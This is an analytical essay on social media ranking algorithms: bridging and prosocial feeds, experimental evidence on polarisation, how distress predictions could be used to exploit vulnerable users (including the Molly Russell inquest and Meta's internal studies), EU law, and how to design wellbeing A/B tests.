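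Suppose 60% of a site's users are Democrats and 40% are Republicans, and they rate posts from 1 to 5. The simplest version scores a post by the lower of the two groups' ratings.

| Post | Democrats | Republicans | Average of all users | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Republicans | 5 | 1 | 3.4 | 1 |
| Attack on Democrats | 1 | 5 | 2.6 | 1 |
| How to find your polling station | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |

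Ranking by the average puts the attack on the smaller party first, while ranking by the lower rating puts the polling guide first, regardless of each party's size. But an accurate report that one party hates would score 1, the same as the attacks, because bridging rewards shared approval whether or not the content is true.

Some researchers use "bridging" more loosely to mean language that tends to make conversations constructive, such as expressions of curiosity or respect. A classifier can detect such language from the text without knowing who approves of it.

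### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of bridging along with other approaches. Of the five rankings tested, a panel of judges chose three from a competition among researchers, and the organisers added the other two. For six months around the 2024 presidential election, a browser extension changed what American participants saw on Facebook, Reddit and X on their computers.

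The two rankings that the organisers added use classifiers from Perspective, the Jigsaw tool, and only reorder existing posts and comments. Jigsaw also paid part of the cost of testing them. The first, Uprank Bridging, averages six qualities of the text: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. The second, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, uses

Score = B − ½P − ½T

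where B is the same average. P is the average of fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined measure of scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. T is the average of toxicity, identity attacks, insults and threats.

Suppose one tenant calmly describes finding a new flat after an eviction (B = 0.5, P = 0.1, T = 0) and another furiously describes how her landlord threw her out (B = 0.6, P = 0.5, T = 0.2). Uprank Bridging puts the furious post first because it scores higher on B. With the penalties, the calm post scores 0.45 and the furious one 0.25, so the order reverses.

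The other three rankings bring in posts that the platform had not chosen:

- Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political fifth of the feed with posts that go against expectations about the parties. Examples in its instructions to GPT-4o include a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for African Americans, and Texas producing more solar energy than California. It also looks for posts that the user would disagree with from sources the user usually agrees with, and the reverse.
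- Diverse Approval replaces posts about politics and social issues with ones that a language model expects both parties to find valuable. It uses the lower of two predicted ratings, as in the example above, and requires at least 3 out of 5 from each side. The designers did not systematically check these predictions against people's real judgements.
- Add News inserts posts from 95 news outlets that rating organisations consider reliable, matched to topics in the user's feed. Half come from moderate outlets and a quarter from each side. They make up at most 15% of the feed.

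The researchers screened more than 250,000 people to find 9,386 who completed the first survey and kept the extension for at least a week. Each ranking went to roughly 1,300 to 1,450 people, and about 2,700 kept the platforms' own rankings. The published group sizes add up to 9,709, apparently because they include people who did not complete the first survey. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey in January 2025, after three to four months with a changed feed, but dropout rates were similar across the groups.

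### What changed

The table gives effects on polarisation and reported experience in standard deviations, and effects on use in minutes per day. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarisation | Experience | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
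| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| All five | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | −0.20* | +0.32* |

The measure of polarisation combines the thermometer with questions about having friends in each party. Across the five rankings, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party fell by 1.5 degrees, from a typical gap of about 40, but the change was not significant at the 5% level. Affective polarisation in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5-degree fall to undoing two and a half years of growth.

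The result came mainly from two rankings, "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic". The other three also had negative estimates, but none was significant. "Diverse Approval", which comes closest to bridging in the strict sense, had the smallest effect. The experiment therefore gives better support for adding reliable news, or for promoting constructive language while penalising hostility, than for bridging by itself. This comparison is tentative because the differences between rankings could be due to chance.

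Use of Facebook and Reddit fell and use of X rose, and the researchers don't know why. Facebook use fell by about 7% relative to an average of about 5.6 minutes a day, and X use rose by about 11% relative to an average of about 3 minutes. These changes look small in minutes because the averages include people who rarely opened a given site. Diverse Approval, by contrast, reduced time on X by half a minute.

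The overall figures for use need some caution because they are almost identical to those for the two Perspective rankings combined, and Stray and colleagues don't explain why. A simple average of the five rows would be −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and only +0.13 on X. The results show that some prosocial rankings can increase use of a platform, but +0.32 may overstate the effect of a typical one on X.

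People also reported worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index. The index covers whether, in the past two weeks on each platform, they had a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, experienced something that affected them negatively, or saw content that was bad for the world. This result came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes.

The paper suggests that bad news is upsetting, that posts which contradict a person's views can be unpleasant, and that both rankings may have replaced posts people valued. The last could be true of Challenging Stereotypes, but Add News didn't delete anything. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, adds that the team had no real chance to try the rankings on users and improve them first.

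The evidence for worse experiences is stronger than the evidence for less polarisation. If the rankings had no effect, chance would produce a change in experience this large in roughly 2 out of 1,000 experiments, and a change in polarisation this large in about 2 out of 100. The polarisation result is less convincing because the study had ten main outcomes, and testing more outcomes makes it more likely that at least one will appear to change by chance.

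The team expects larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranking, partly because the extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. Less polarised users might also share less polarising posts, and politicians and journalists might write differently if a different style reached more people. These are good reasons to expect larger effects, but the experiment couldn't test them. Some writers might also learn to put their attacks inside personal stories.

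The existing results suggest that effects shrink as the test gets closer to ordinary use. Seven minutes with a mock feed made a difference of 5 degrees, a week on X in Piccardi and colleagues' study made a difference of 2, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found a difference of 1.5. This comparison favours the Challenge, because its figure includes cooler feelings towards people's own party, while Piccardi and colleagues' figure counts only warmth towards the other side.

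### Correcting people's picture of others

A feed can also mislead people about what others think. A few very active users write a large share of political posts, so a reader may conclude that most people are as angry as those users. Brady and colleagues tested a remedy in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, using Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. According to a summary of the study, 2,000 American partisans spent eight weeks in late 2024 with one of three feeds: an engagement ranking, newest-first order, or a "diversified extremity" ranking. The last held back the most prolific posters, reduced toxicity and promoted constructive dialogue.

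Compared with newest-first order, the engagement ranking increased moralised, emotional and group-against-group content by 5.1% before the election and 23.1% after it. It also made people about 5 points less accurate in their beliefs about which behaviour others approve of. Diversified extremity had 6–7% less of this content than the engagement ranking and improved the accuracy of those beliefs, but had no significant effect on hostility. After the election, people enjoyed Bluesky less with the engagement ranking, while diversified extremity preserved or improved their enjoyment.

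The researchers expected people to overestimate how much toxic political talk their peers would accept, but people underestimated it. A more accurate picture of their peers could therefore make people less civil. Accuracy may still be worth having, but a company can't assume that improving it will also improve civility.

Burton and colleagues (2026) compared agreement with factual accuracy. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes their experiment, which had two stages. First, 500 Americans, half of them liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Then 1,000 others stated their beliefs on the topics, saw three posts and stated their beliefs again. Five methods supplied the posts:

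- random choice
- the most engagement of any kind
- the most approval from the reader's own political side
- approval from both sides (bridging)
- the greatest expected improvement in the accuracy of the group's beliefs ("intelligence-based" ranking)

Posts approved by the reader's own side produced the most polarised and least accurate beliefs. Bridging increased agreement between liberals and conservatives on some topics. Intelligence-based ranking made factual judgements more accurate than random or engagement-based ranking. The university's account gives no effect sizes, and three posts are very different from a daily feed, but the experiment separates increasing agreement from improving accuracy, two aims that are easy to confuse.

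Suppose liberals expect unemployment to be 3% next year, conservatives expect 5%, and it turns out to be 6%. If a bridging feed brings everyone's estimate to 4%, the groups agree completely, but the average error is still 2 points and the conservatives are further from the truth than before.

Participants also rated the feeds that misled them most as more "insightful". A company that trained its ranking on satisfaction surveys might therefore choose the feed that left people with the least accurate beliefs.

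### Less polarised, but better off?

Making people feel less hostile doesn't necessarily make them better off. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge measured both hostility and wellbeing. Its wellbeing questions asked how often people had felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, and how often their days had been filled with things that interested them. The average change in wellbeing was −0.003 standard deviations, and the margin of error makes a benefit of more than about 0.03 unlikely. The lack of a larger effect isn't surprising, since participants spent only about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites on their computers. Add News had the largest effect on polarisation but also the worst effect on reported experience, so a change that reduces polarisation can also make people's experience worse.

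The thermometer gap can also narrow because people become disillusioned with their own party. They then count as less polarised, though this is hard to call an improvement. In this experiment, people felt slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, by similar amounts, but neither change was significant on its own.

A defender could reply that the rankings are meant mainly to benefit other people. Ruth might put up with a slightly less pleasant feed if it made her a better neighbour. This is reasonable, and the experiment gives it some support, because people's trust in others in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100. For the most serious social harms, however, the rankings had no significant effect on support for partisan violence, and the mock feeds had none on support for undemocratic practices.

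Researchers also disagree about whether hostility between parties leads to either of these, as Stray and colleagues acknowledge. If it doesn't, affective polarisation is a poor proxy for the health of a democracy, and a company could reduce it without making elections any safer. The case for reducing it would then rest on hostility being bad in itself. Piccardi and colleagues' results partly support that view, since people were less angry and sad while using the changed feed.

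### Who may choose the aim?

A platform that ranks for social aims is trying to change its users' political attitudes. The best argument for allowing this is that ranking by engagement changes them too. The Twitter audit found that engagement ranking left people feeling worse about their political opponents, and on Bluesky it raised people's estimates of how much the parties dislike each other. Jia and colleagues argue that people can at least measure and adjust an explicit aim.

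Stray and colleagues add that they want to make conflict less destructive, not to eliminate it or enforce consensus. The effect on hostility did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans in either the mock feeds or the experiment on X, which is some evidence of even-handedness.

However, a change that affects readers equally may not affect politicians equally. Suppose the classifier flags 20% of the posts by one party's candidates and 10% of the other's, and flagged posts lose all their readers. If all posts would otherwise get similar audiences, the first party loses a fifth of its audience during a campaign and the second loses a tenth. This may be fair if the first party's candidates are more abusive, but that party will reasonably want to know who defined abuse.

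The definitions contain political judgements. Perspective's "moral outrage" covers anger at people who seem to violate the author's ethical standards, so it would include a witness's furious account of a police beating. Opposition to bipartisanship is one of the eight anti-democratic attitudes, so an abolitionist who refused to compromise with slaveholders would have been rated anti-democratic on that item. Jia and colleagues recognise that anger can be an appropriate response to injustice, and recommend balancing several values instead of pursuing one, though somebody would still have to decide how much weight each value gets.

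Consent is another difficulty, because people in these experiments agreed to take part, but most users of a platform would not know that the ranking had changed. On X, 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience. In the mock feeds, people felt that the platform threatened free speech when it put posts behind warnings, but not when it moved or replaced them. A company might take a lack of complaints as approval when people can't see what it is doing.

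Burton and colleagues suggest that regulation may be necessary, because companies have little commercial reason to change. Requiring platforms to test and publish the political effects of their rankings would be fairly safe. It would be much more dangerous to tell platforms which attitudes to encourage, because a government could classify criticism of itself as "distrust".

Letting users choose the ranking avoids most of these objections. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building open-source tools that will let people on Bluesky pick or create prosocial feeds. But the people who choose such a feed may already be the least hostile. A company could reach more of the others by making a prosocial ranking the default and letting people switch it off, but it would then choose the political aim for everyone who never opens the settings. Such a default is easier to defend if it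 penalises threats and insults, which people of any party can make, than if it penalises outrage or opposition to compromise.

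## How the same models can be used against users

Whoever sets the weights in a ranking can also set them against the user. Suppose a company has a model that predicts d, the probability that a post will leave a particular user distressed, and ranks posts by

Score = V − w × d

where V is the score from the value model. A positive w moves upsetting posts down, and a negative w moves them up. Here is an invented example for a woman whose relationship has just ended.

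| Post | V | d | Score, w = 5 | Score, w = 0 | Score, w = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row about a cheating boyfriend | 6 | 0.40 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 8.00 |
| "Signs that nobody will ever love you" | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 9.00 |
| Soup recipe | 4 | 0.05 | 3.75 | 4.00 | 4.25 |

Changing only the sign of the weight, from 5 to −5, moves the video about never being loved from last place to first. A model that can tell which of two posts is more distressing 90% of the time is equally accurate whether the company wants to spare her or upset her. Any improvement that helps protect users therefore also helps exploit them. The same risk applies to models that predict how pleasant a video is, and to harm detectors built on a recommender's embeddings.

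A miserable user may scroll for longer or buy something she would refuse on a better day, so a company may benefit from her distress, though hardly any company wants distress for its own sake. A company that wanted to exploit this would find it more useful to predict whether a user is distressed now than whether a post will distress her.

Exploiting users can also require a less accurate model than protecting them does. Suppose one user in 1,000 is in a crisis. As with rare harmful posts, even an accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms, with perhaps only 8% of flagged users in a crisis. A company could hardly justify restricting every flagged account. But a lender advertising expensive loans would lose only the price of an advert on each false alarm, and by targeting flagged users it would reach over 80 times as many people in a crisis as it would by advertising to the same number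 of users at random.

In Harvard Gazette's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’*, the historian of science Rebecca Lemov recalls an experiment published in 2014, in which Facebook made the feeds of 689,003 users more positive or more negative without their knowledge. Judging by their behaviour, some users became slightly more depressed and others slightly less. Behaviour on Facebook is an uncertain guide to mood, but the experiment shows that a company could adjust feeds this way on a large scale long before today's models.

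### Exploitation that nobody intends

Someone can deliberately exploit users by targeting them when they are vulnerable, for example by selling diet pills to teenagers on days when they dislike their bodies. Exploitation can also happen without anyone intending it, because a system trained to increase engagement can learn which posts unhappy people respond to and show them those posts.

Suppose 5% of a user's feed is sad videos. He finishes 60% of these and 40% of the others, and each day the system matches the share of sad videos in his feed to their share of the videos he finished the day before. The ratio of sad videos to others then grows by half every day, so sad videos make up about 29% of his feed after five days and 75% after ten. Real systems mix in other content and change more slowly. None of these steps requires a variable called "sadness" or an employee who knows that he is sad.

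Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein told the Harvard Gazette that manipulation is influence that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice, a definition that could cover both cases. He likes recommendation algorithms, but says they become manipulative when they exploit a lack of information or biases such as a focus on the short term. On this view, the user with the sad videos has a complaint even if the company meant him no harm. Intent still matters when choosing a remedy. A ban on targeting unhappy people would stop the seller of diet pills, but it wouldn't affect a ranking formula that doesn't include unhappiness.

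### Molly Russell

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, took her own life in November 2017. Gizmodo Australia, citing the Guardian, reports that she had viewed and interacted with more than 2,000 Instagram posts about suicide, self-harm or depression, and that her Pinterest account held hundreds of images related to self-harm. Pinterest had also emailed her recommendations with titles such as "10 depression pins you might like". The Independent's *Pinterest ‘sorry’ after Molly Russell was sent email promoting ‘10 depression pins’* reports that Pinterest apologised for these emails at the inquest.

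BBC News' *Molly Russell* reports that the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded in 2022 that Russell died while suffering from the "negative effects of online content". He also found that the material had likely contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". Leigh Day, the family's solicitors, report in *A family’s battle against the tech giants* that he also found some of the content romanticised self-harm and discouraged young people from talking to those who might have helped.

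These findings are serious but limited. Molly already had a depressive illness, and a "more than minimal" contribution is much less than a sole cause. An English inquest can't decide civil or criminal liability, and this one didn't find that anyone at Pinterest or Instagram had set out to reach depressed teenagers. Molly's family nevertheless say, in Leigh Day's *Molly Russell’s family call for urgent changes to online safety*, that the conclusion formally held tech platforms responsible for a child's death.

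The email's title suggests how the harm came about. Pinterest's system had apparently identified the Pins correctly as being about depression, but wrongly treated the subject like any other interest.

Walker sent his report on preventing future deaths, *Molly Russell* (Walker, 2022), to the government, Pinterest, Meta, Snap and Twitter. One of his six concerns was that algorithms provided content together with adverts. In its reply, *Regulation 28 Report concerning Molly Russell* (Pinterest, 2022), Pinterest promised several changes by the end of 2023. It would develop automated signals to limit how much depressive content teenagers see, for example by not offering "more like this" after a teenager views a Pin that may be depressive. It would also work to keep such content out of its emails and search suggestions. Pinterest has to predict which Pins are depressive to do this, and the same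 predictions could also be used to select those Pins for emails.

Blocking searches wouldn't have been enough. Pinterest says its list of sensitive searches had over 50,000 terms by then, but a girl who receives recommendations by email hasn't searched for anything. Judson Hoffman, the company's head of community operations, told the inquest that content breaking its rules on self-harm "still likely exists on our platform", according to LBC's *Boss admits Pinterest ‘not safe’ when Molly Russell used site*.

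Hedrih (2026), in *Feed recommendations are the most common way teens encounter self-harm content*, reports that roughly a third of pupils at English secondary schools had seen material about self-harm online within the previous month. Most of them hadn't searched for it, and it usually reached them through their feeds. This weakens the defence that feeds only give teenagers what they ask for, although not all of these pupils will have been harmed.

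Advertisers can profit from such content without choosing to. In *Pervasive-by-design* (2025), the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity set up in Molly's memory, describes make-up and beauty adverts next to harmful material on TikTok. An advertiser who asks to reach teenage girls interested in beauty may reach some of them when they are especially vulnerable.

### A pitch about insecure teenagers

A document from Facebook's Australian office comes closer to deliberate exploitation. The newspaper *The Australian* first reported on it in 2017. According to SFist (2017), two Facebook executives wrote the confidential document, reportedly for a pitch to a major Australian bank. It purported to show advertisers how to reach teenagers as young as 14, including at "moments when young people need a confidence boost". MediaPost adds that it described how Facebook could use posts, photos and interactions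 to estimate when young people felt, for example, worthless, stressed or anxious. The analysis reportedly covered 6.4 million young Australians and New Zealanders.

Facebook replied in *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* that it did not offer tools to target people by emotional state. It said the research was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, was based on anonymous, aggregated data, and had never been used to target adverts. It also admitted that the research had not gone through the company's review process.

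If this reply is accurate, Facebook had measured vulnerability and described it to an advertiser, but had not sold access to vulnerable individuals. That difference is important, but aggregated data can still help an advertiser exploit people. Suppose the data shows that 10% of teenagers feel insecure at a typical hour and 20% do on Sunday evenings. A bank that advertises to all teenagers on Sunday evenings would reach twice as many insecure ones per advert, without knowing who they are.

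### What Meta found on Instagram

In October 2025, Reuters reported on an internal study in which Meta's researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers and examined the posts Instagram had shown them. For the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, 10.5% of what they saw was what Meta called "eating disorder adjacent" content, such as a prominent display of a body part or a harsh judgement about someone's figure. For the other teenagers, the share was 3.3%.

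The vulnerable teenagers saw about three times as much of the content most likely to trouble them. Unintended exploitation would produce this pattern, but the researchers said the study couldn't establish whether the exposure or the dissatisfaction came first. Teenagers who dislike their bodies may linger over such posts, the posts may make them dislike their bodies, or both. The study also found that Meta's existing tools for catching content that breaks its rules had missed 98.5% of the sensitive content. A company can't reduce this exposure without a way to detect such content, which would also make it easier to find the teenagers who respond to it.

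Meta knew about the pattern, which changes how to judge it. An engagement formula may find vulnerable people without anyone noticing, but a company that has measured the result and leaves the formula alone is choosing to do so.

Intent was also at issue in Los Angeles, where Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified in February 2026. ConsumerAffairs' *Researchers launch major study into TikTok algorithm’s impact on teens* reports that a 20-year-old plaintiff alleged companies had intentionally designed Instagram and other platforms to addict young users. This allegation differs from the one about the Australian document. Proof that a company meant to make a feed hard to put down would not show that it meant to single out unhappy people, although the feed could still hold them longest because they find it hardest to stop.

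### Depressive symptoms and what feeds show

In a pilot study published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in June 2026, Carole Leung and colleagues looked for a link between people's feeds and their mood. epocrates' *Content, not screen time, tied to depression* (2026) reports that they recruited 60 students, mostly women, from undergraduate psychology courses. Their average age was 20. Each student watched short videos from their own TikTok or Instagram account and from new accounts with no viewing history.

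Meanwhile, scalp sensors recorded frontal alpha asymmetry, the balance of activity between the left and right sides of the front of the brain. Researchers treat relatively more activity on the right as a sign of more negative emotional processing. Leung and colleagues also sorted the personal videos by subject and rated those about friendships and romantic partners as positive, neutral or negative. These relationship videos made up about a fifth of the recommendations on people's accounts.

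People with more depressive symptoms saw fewer positive videos about relationships and more neutral and negative ones, even after the researchers accounted for sex and total screen time. Their brain activity also showed a more negative pattern while they watched videos from their own feeds, but not while they watched generic videos. On average, however, personal feeds did not produce a more negative response, and people said they liked their own recommendations more.

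The study can't show that feeds cause depression, because the researchers observed people's existing feeds without changing them. Low mood may lead people to watch sad videos, which the system then recommends more often. Something else, such as a break-up, may also make someone depressed and lead them to watch sad videos. Adjusting for screen time doesn't rule this out, since a break-up may change what someone watches without changing how long they watch.

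Other research confirms that mood can affect what people choose. In *How to Hack Media Choices to Improve Mental Health* (Russell, 2026), lonely students tended to choose media likely to make them feel worse, while depressed or anxious students tended to choose media that might improve their mood. If the depressed participants in the pilot study chose the same way, their choices alone wouldn't explain why they saw fewer positive videos. Loneliness might explain it, since lonely people are often depressed too.

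The sample is also small. For example, a correlation of 0.30 among 60 people would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.51, so the true correlation could be close to zero or fairly strong. Psychology students may not resemble other users.

A company could exploit depressed users, for example through advertising, without knowing what causes depression. If their feeds look different from other people's, the company can use the difference to find them, whether the depression or the difference came first. The study doesn't show how accurately anyone could do this, since a difference between groups may be a poor guide to whether a particular person is depressed. A system meant to protect users would also need to know whether changing the feed would help.

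### Does an explicit model make things worse?

Engagement models already find people's weaknesses, so an explicit model of distress may add little danger. Pinterest recommended depressing images to Molly without any measure of her wellbeing. If a company does predict distress, an auditor could compare the distress predicted from recommendations to teenagers and to adults, or before and after a change to the ranking. The auditor could also check whether the ranking gives predicted distress a positive or negative weight. A system that predicts only clicks can still find vulnerable users, but it gives people who want to protect them nothing comparable to check.

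This argument is persuasive about the ranking itself, though an audit that relied on the company's own model would miss whatever the model missed. It is less persuasive about what other people might do with the predictions if they got hold of them.

A list of people labelled "insecure" is much more useful to an advertiser than a list of 256 numbers. The label also makes it possible to increase users' distress beyond the point where doing so raises engagement. In the example of the woman after her break-up, the most upsetting video ranked second when distress had no weight, and ranked first only when the weight was reversed to favour distress.

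An employee could look up a former partner's score. A team responsible for increasing use of the app might find that people with high scores respond well to late-night notifications, and might not investigate why. An attacker who stole the scores could blackmail the people on the list or sell their names to fraudsters. Stolen embeddings would be less immediately useful, but anyone who had them and labels for a few hundred users could train a probe to recover much of the same information.

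A company can avoid some of this danger by scoring posts instead of people. Pinterest's plan to withhold "more like this" requires the user's age and an estimate of whether the Pin is depressive, but not an estimate of whether she is depressed. But anyone with those Pin scores and her viewing history can work out what share of the Pins she saw were depressive, much as Pinterest's researchers estimated users' affinity for slop. That share may be a fair guide to her mood.

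Scores for posts also can't protect people who react unusually. A cheerful video about a new baby may be very painful for someone who has had a miscarriage. Broad categories of people are poor guides to who is vulnerable. *Researchers Embrace Complexity in Social Media and Teen Mental Health* (Bernard, 2026) describes a 100-day study of 479 Dutch teenagers that found no statistically reliable effect of age, gender or clarity of self-image on the risk from social media, though the sample may have been too small to detect one. Still, a company that wants to protect individuals will often need predictions about each person, which are also the most valuable predictions to steal.

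The case for building an explicit model is therefore good where it scores posts, and depends on the safeguards where it scores people.

### Keeping the predictions out of the wrong hands

The obvious safeguard, keeping safety predictions away from the advertising and growth teams, would stop an advertising team from using a distress score to choose whom to target. It would not have prevented the analysis in the Australian document, which used posts, photos and interactions rather than a safety model's output.

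Keeping safety predictions completely separate from other systems would have made the emails to Molly harder to prevent. Companies send such emails to bring people back to the app, and the system that writes them needs to know which Pins to leave out. A better rule would let other systems use safety predictions to withhold something but never to select it. For example, the email system could submit ten Pins and receive a "no" for some of them, without seeing any scores. Even this reveals a little, because anyone who sees that a user gets many refusals can guess why.

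Deleting scores quickly would reduce the damage from a theft. If the company deletes each score after a day, a thief who gets in once in October can't learn who was desperate in March. Deletion doesn't hinder someone who targets people as their scores appear, because they need only the current score. It also removes evidence that an auditor might need, so the company would have to keep totals or a protected sample.

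Logging every use of the scores would help to catch an employee who looked up a former partner, if somebody reads the log. It would not have recorded the Australian research, which didn't use such scores. A log is also little use against exploitation that managers have approved. Nor would it have flagged the emails to Molly or the body-focused posts on Instagram, because an automated ranking that is working normally produces no suspicious entry.

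### Audits from outside

Outside auditors could have found the depression emails fairly easily by opening an account as a 14-year-old, saving some sad quotations and waiting for the recommendations. Pinterest promised something similar in its letter to the coroner, saying it would have an outside content-checking service test its progress on self-harm and suicide content.

Test accounts don't behave like real teenagers, so researchers also collect data from real teenagers. ConsumerAffairs describes a four-year audit of TikTok, led by Munmun De Choudhury at Georgia Tech, that uses archives shared voluntarily by more than 10,000 British adolescents, including what they watched and posted. The team relies on donated data partly because platforms have restricted researchers' access to their systems. People who donate their data may differ from those who don't, and a four-year study is too slow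 to warn anyone about recent changes to a platform.

Such an audit might have revealed the pattern that Meta found on Instagram, if the auditors had also asked teenagers how they felt about their bodies. It would not have revealed the Australian document, because a teenager's feed doesn't show what a company tells advertisers. The public learned of that document from a leak.

### What the law forbids

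Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban covers systems that materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be either the system's objective or its effect, so a company can violate the ban without intending to.

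The ban could therefore in principle cover an engagement ranking that drew a depressed child towards self-harm content, but a regulator would have to show that the system had exploited her age or illness, materially distorted her behaviour and was likely to cause significant harm. A study like the one with 60 students would not be enough. The list of vulnerabilities is also short. Depression may count as a disability if it is severe, but a woman who is heartbroken for a month probably isn't covered. The Act's separate ban on inferring emotions wouldn't help her because it applies only in workplaces and schools. Sunstein's proposed right not to be manipulated would be broader, but a court would need a clear test for telling manipulation from ordinary persuasion.

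The Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing adverts based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. It also bans showing users of any age adverts based on profiling with sensitive data, such as health data. If these rules had applied in Australia in 2017, they would have stopped Facebook from aiming adverts at individual 14-year-olds who seemed insecure, but would still have let it give a bank a report on teenagers' moods and let the bank advertise to everyone on Sunday evenings.

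The advertising rules also do not cover the feed itself. The emails to Molly were recommendations rather than adverts, and so were the posts Meta studied on Instagram. Pinterest had already stopped showing targeted adverts to British teenagers when it replied to the coroner, but it wrote that the other content available to them was the same as for adults.

Other parts of the Digital Services Act do apply to recommendations. In February 2026, Bernard reports, the EU announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Act. A case about design doesn't require proof that anyone chose to target vulnerable people, so it is better suited than an advertising ban to harm that an engagement objective causes by itself. But a less addictive app could still recommend harmful posts to a depressed teenager, even if she spent less time on it.

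## Testing whether users are better off

Suppose Ruth's video company has built a new ranking that takes predicted satisfaction into account and ranks crash-diet videos lower. A two-week A/B test would show whether people watch more and press "not interested" less. The company needs a larger and longer test to find out whether users' lives go better, and it should write the plan before the test starts.

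### Writing the plan

The company should first choose its main outcome. If it measures 20 unrelated outcomes and the ranking affects none of them, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% significance test by luck. *Evaluating recommender systems* (Pattrn Analytics & Intelligence, 2023), a report for Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, compares the choice of method to a "garden of forking paths", where the person choosing can influence the result without meaning to.

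Next, the company randomly assigns users to the new ranking or the old one and keeps them on it throughout the test. Some companies instead keep moving users to whichever version is doing better. This saves money when the test measures clicks, but it would end a wellbeing test before outcomes such as sleep had time to change.

The company also needs to record what people saw. If views of crash-diet videos fall by 90% and nobody's mood changes, that is evidence that the videos weren't affecting mood much. If views fall by only 2%, the ranking change barely altered what people saw, so the company can't tell from the test whether the videos affect mood.

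The test should run for months, because both the users and the model adapt. Stray and colleagues cite research suggesting that users take about three months to respond fully to a platform change.

An average can hide harm to a small group. Suppose the new ranking raises wellbeing by 0.02 standard deviations for 98% of users, but lowers it by 0.5 for the other 2%, who are recovering from eating disorders and have lost the recovery videos they relied on. The average rises by about 0.01, so a company that looked only at the average might launch the ranking. The test plan should therefore identify the groups most at risk and include extra recruitment from them, since a random sample of 5,000 users would include only about 100 of the people harmed in this example. It should also specify how much harm would stop the test early.

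### Four kinds of question

The company could ask users about single videos, recent bad experiences, their current mood or their life as a whole. The timings below are estimates based on what each question covers.

| Measure | Example | When a ranking change could show up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item survey | "Was this video worth your time?" | The same day | Ignores the rest of the evening |
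| Recent bad experiences | "In the past two weeks, did anything you saw here upset you?" | After about two weeks | Relies on memory, and on noticing the harm |
| Momentary mood | "How do you feel right now?" | Within hours | Depends heavily on whatever else is happening |
| Life satisfaction | "How satisfied are you with your life?" | After months, if at all | Depends mostly on health, money and relationships |

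If the ranking changed during the period a survey question covers, the answers mix users' experiences of the old and new feeds. When users are asked about the past four weeks two weeks after the change, half of that time was spent on the old feed, so a steady effect would look about half its true size.

Momentary mood can change quickly, but the change may not last, as Piccardi and colleagues found on X. To measure mood fairly, researchers prompt people at random times to report how they feel, a method called experience sampling. Stray and colleagues similarly put one question a week, chosen at random from five, into participants' feeds, which kept the burden on participants low.

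For Ruth's company, reports of bad experiences would be a good early warning, and mood over the past few weeks would be a sensible main outcome. Life satisfaction is closest to what the company ultimately cares about, but a feed would have to change a great deal to affect it. Item surveys are the weakest test of this ranking because the company trained it to do well on them, as with UTIS at Meta.

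### How many people it takes

For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level. The 0.84 comes from asking for 80% power, which means that a real effect of size d would produce a statistically significant result four times out of five.

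| Effect (standard deviations) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people, so asking a four-week question two weeks after the change would be an expensive mistake.

Repeated surveys reduce these numbers. People differ from each other far more than a feed is likely to change them, and a survey before the test lets researchers allow for much of that difference. Several surveys afterwards also average out good and bad days. If any two answers from the same person have a correlation of r, then one survey before the change and k surveys after it multiply the required number by

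(1 + (k − 1)r)/k − r²

With r = 0.6 and an effect of 0.03:

| Surveys | People per group |
|---|---|
| One after | 17,400 |
| One before, one after | 11,200 |
| One before, four after | 5,900 |

Each further survey of the same people helps less. Even with unlimited surveys, the test would need about 4,200 people, because asking the same person again is less informative than asking someone new. The calculation also assumes the effect is fully present at every later survey. If it builds up slowly, the early surveys dilute the measured effect.

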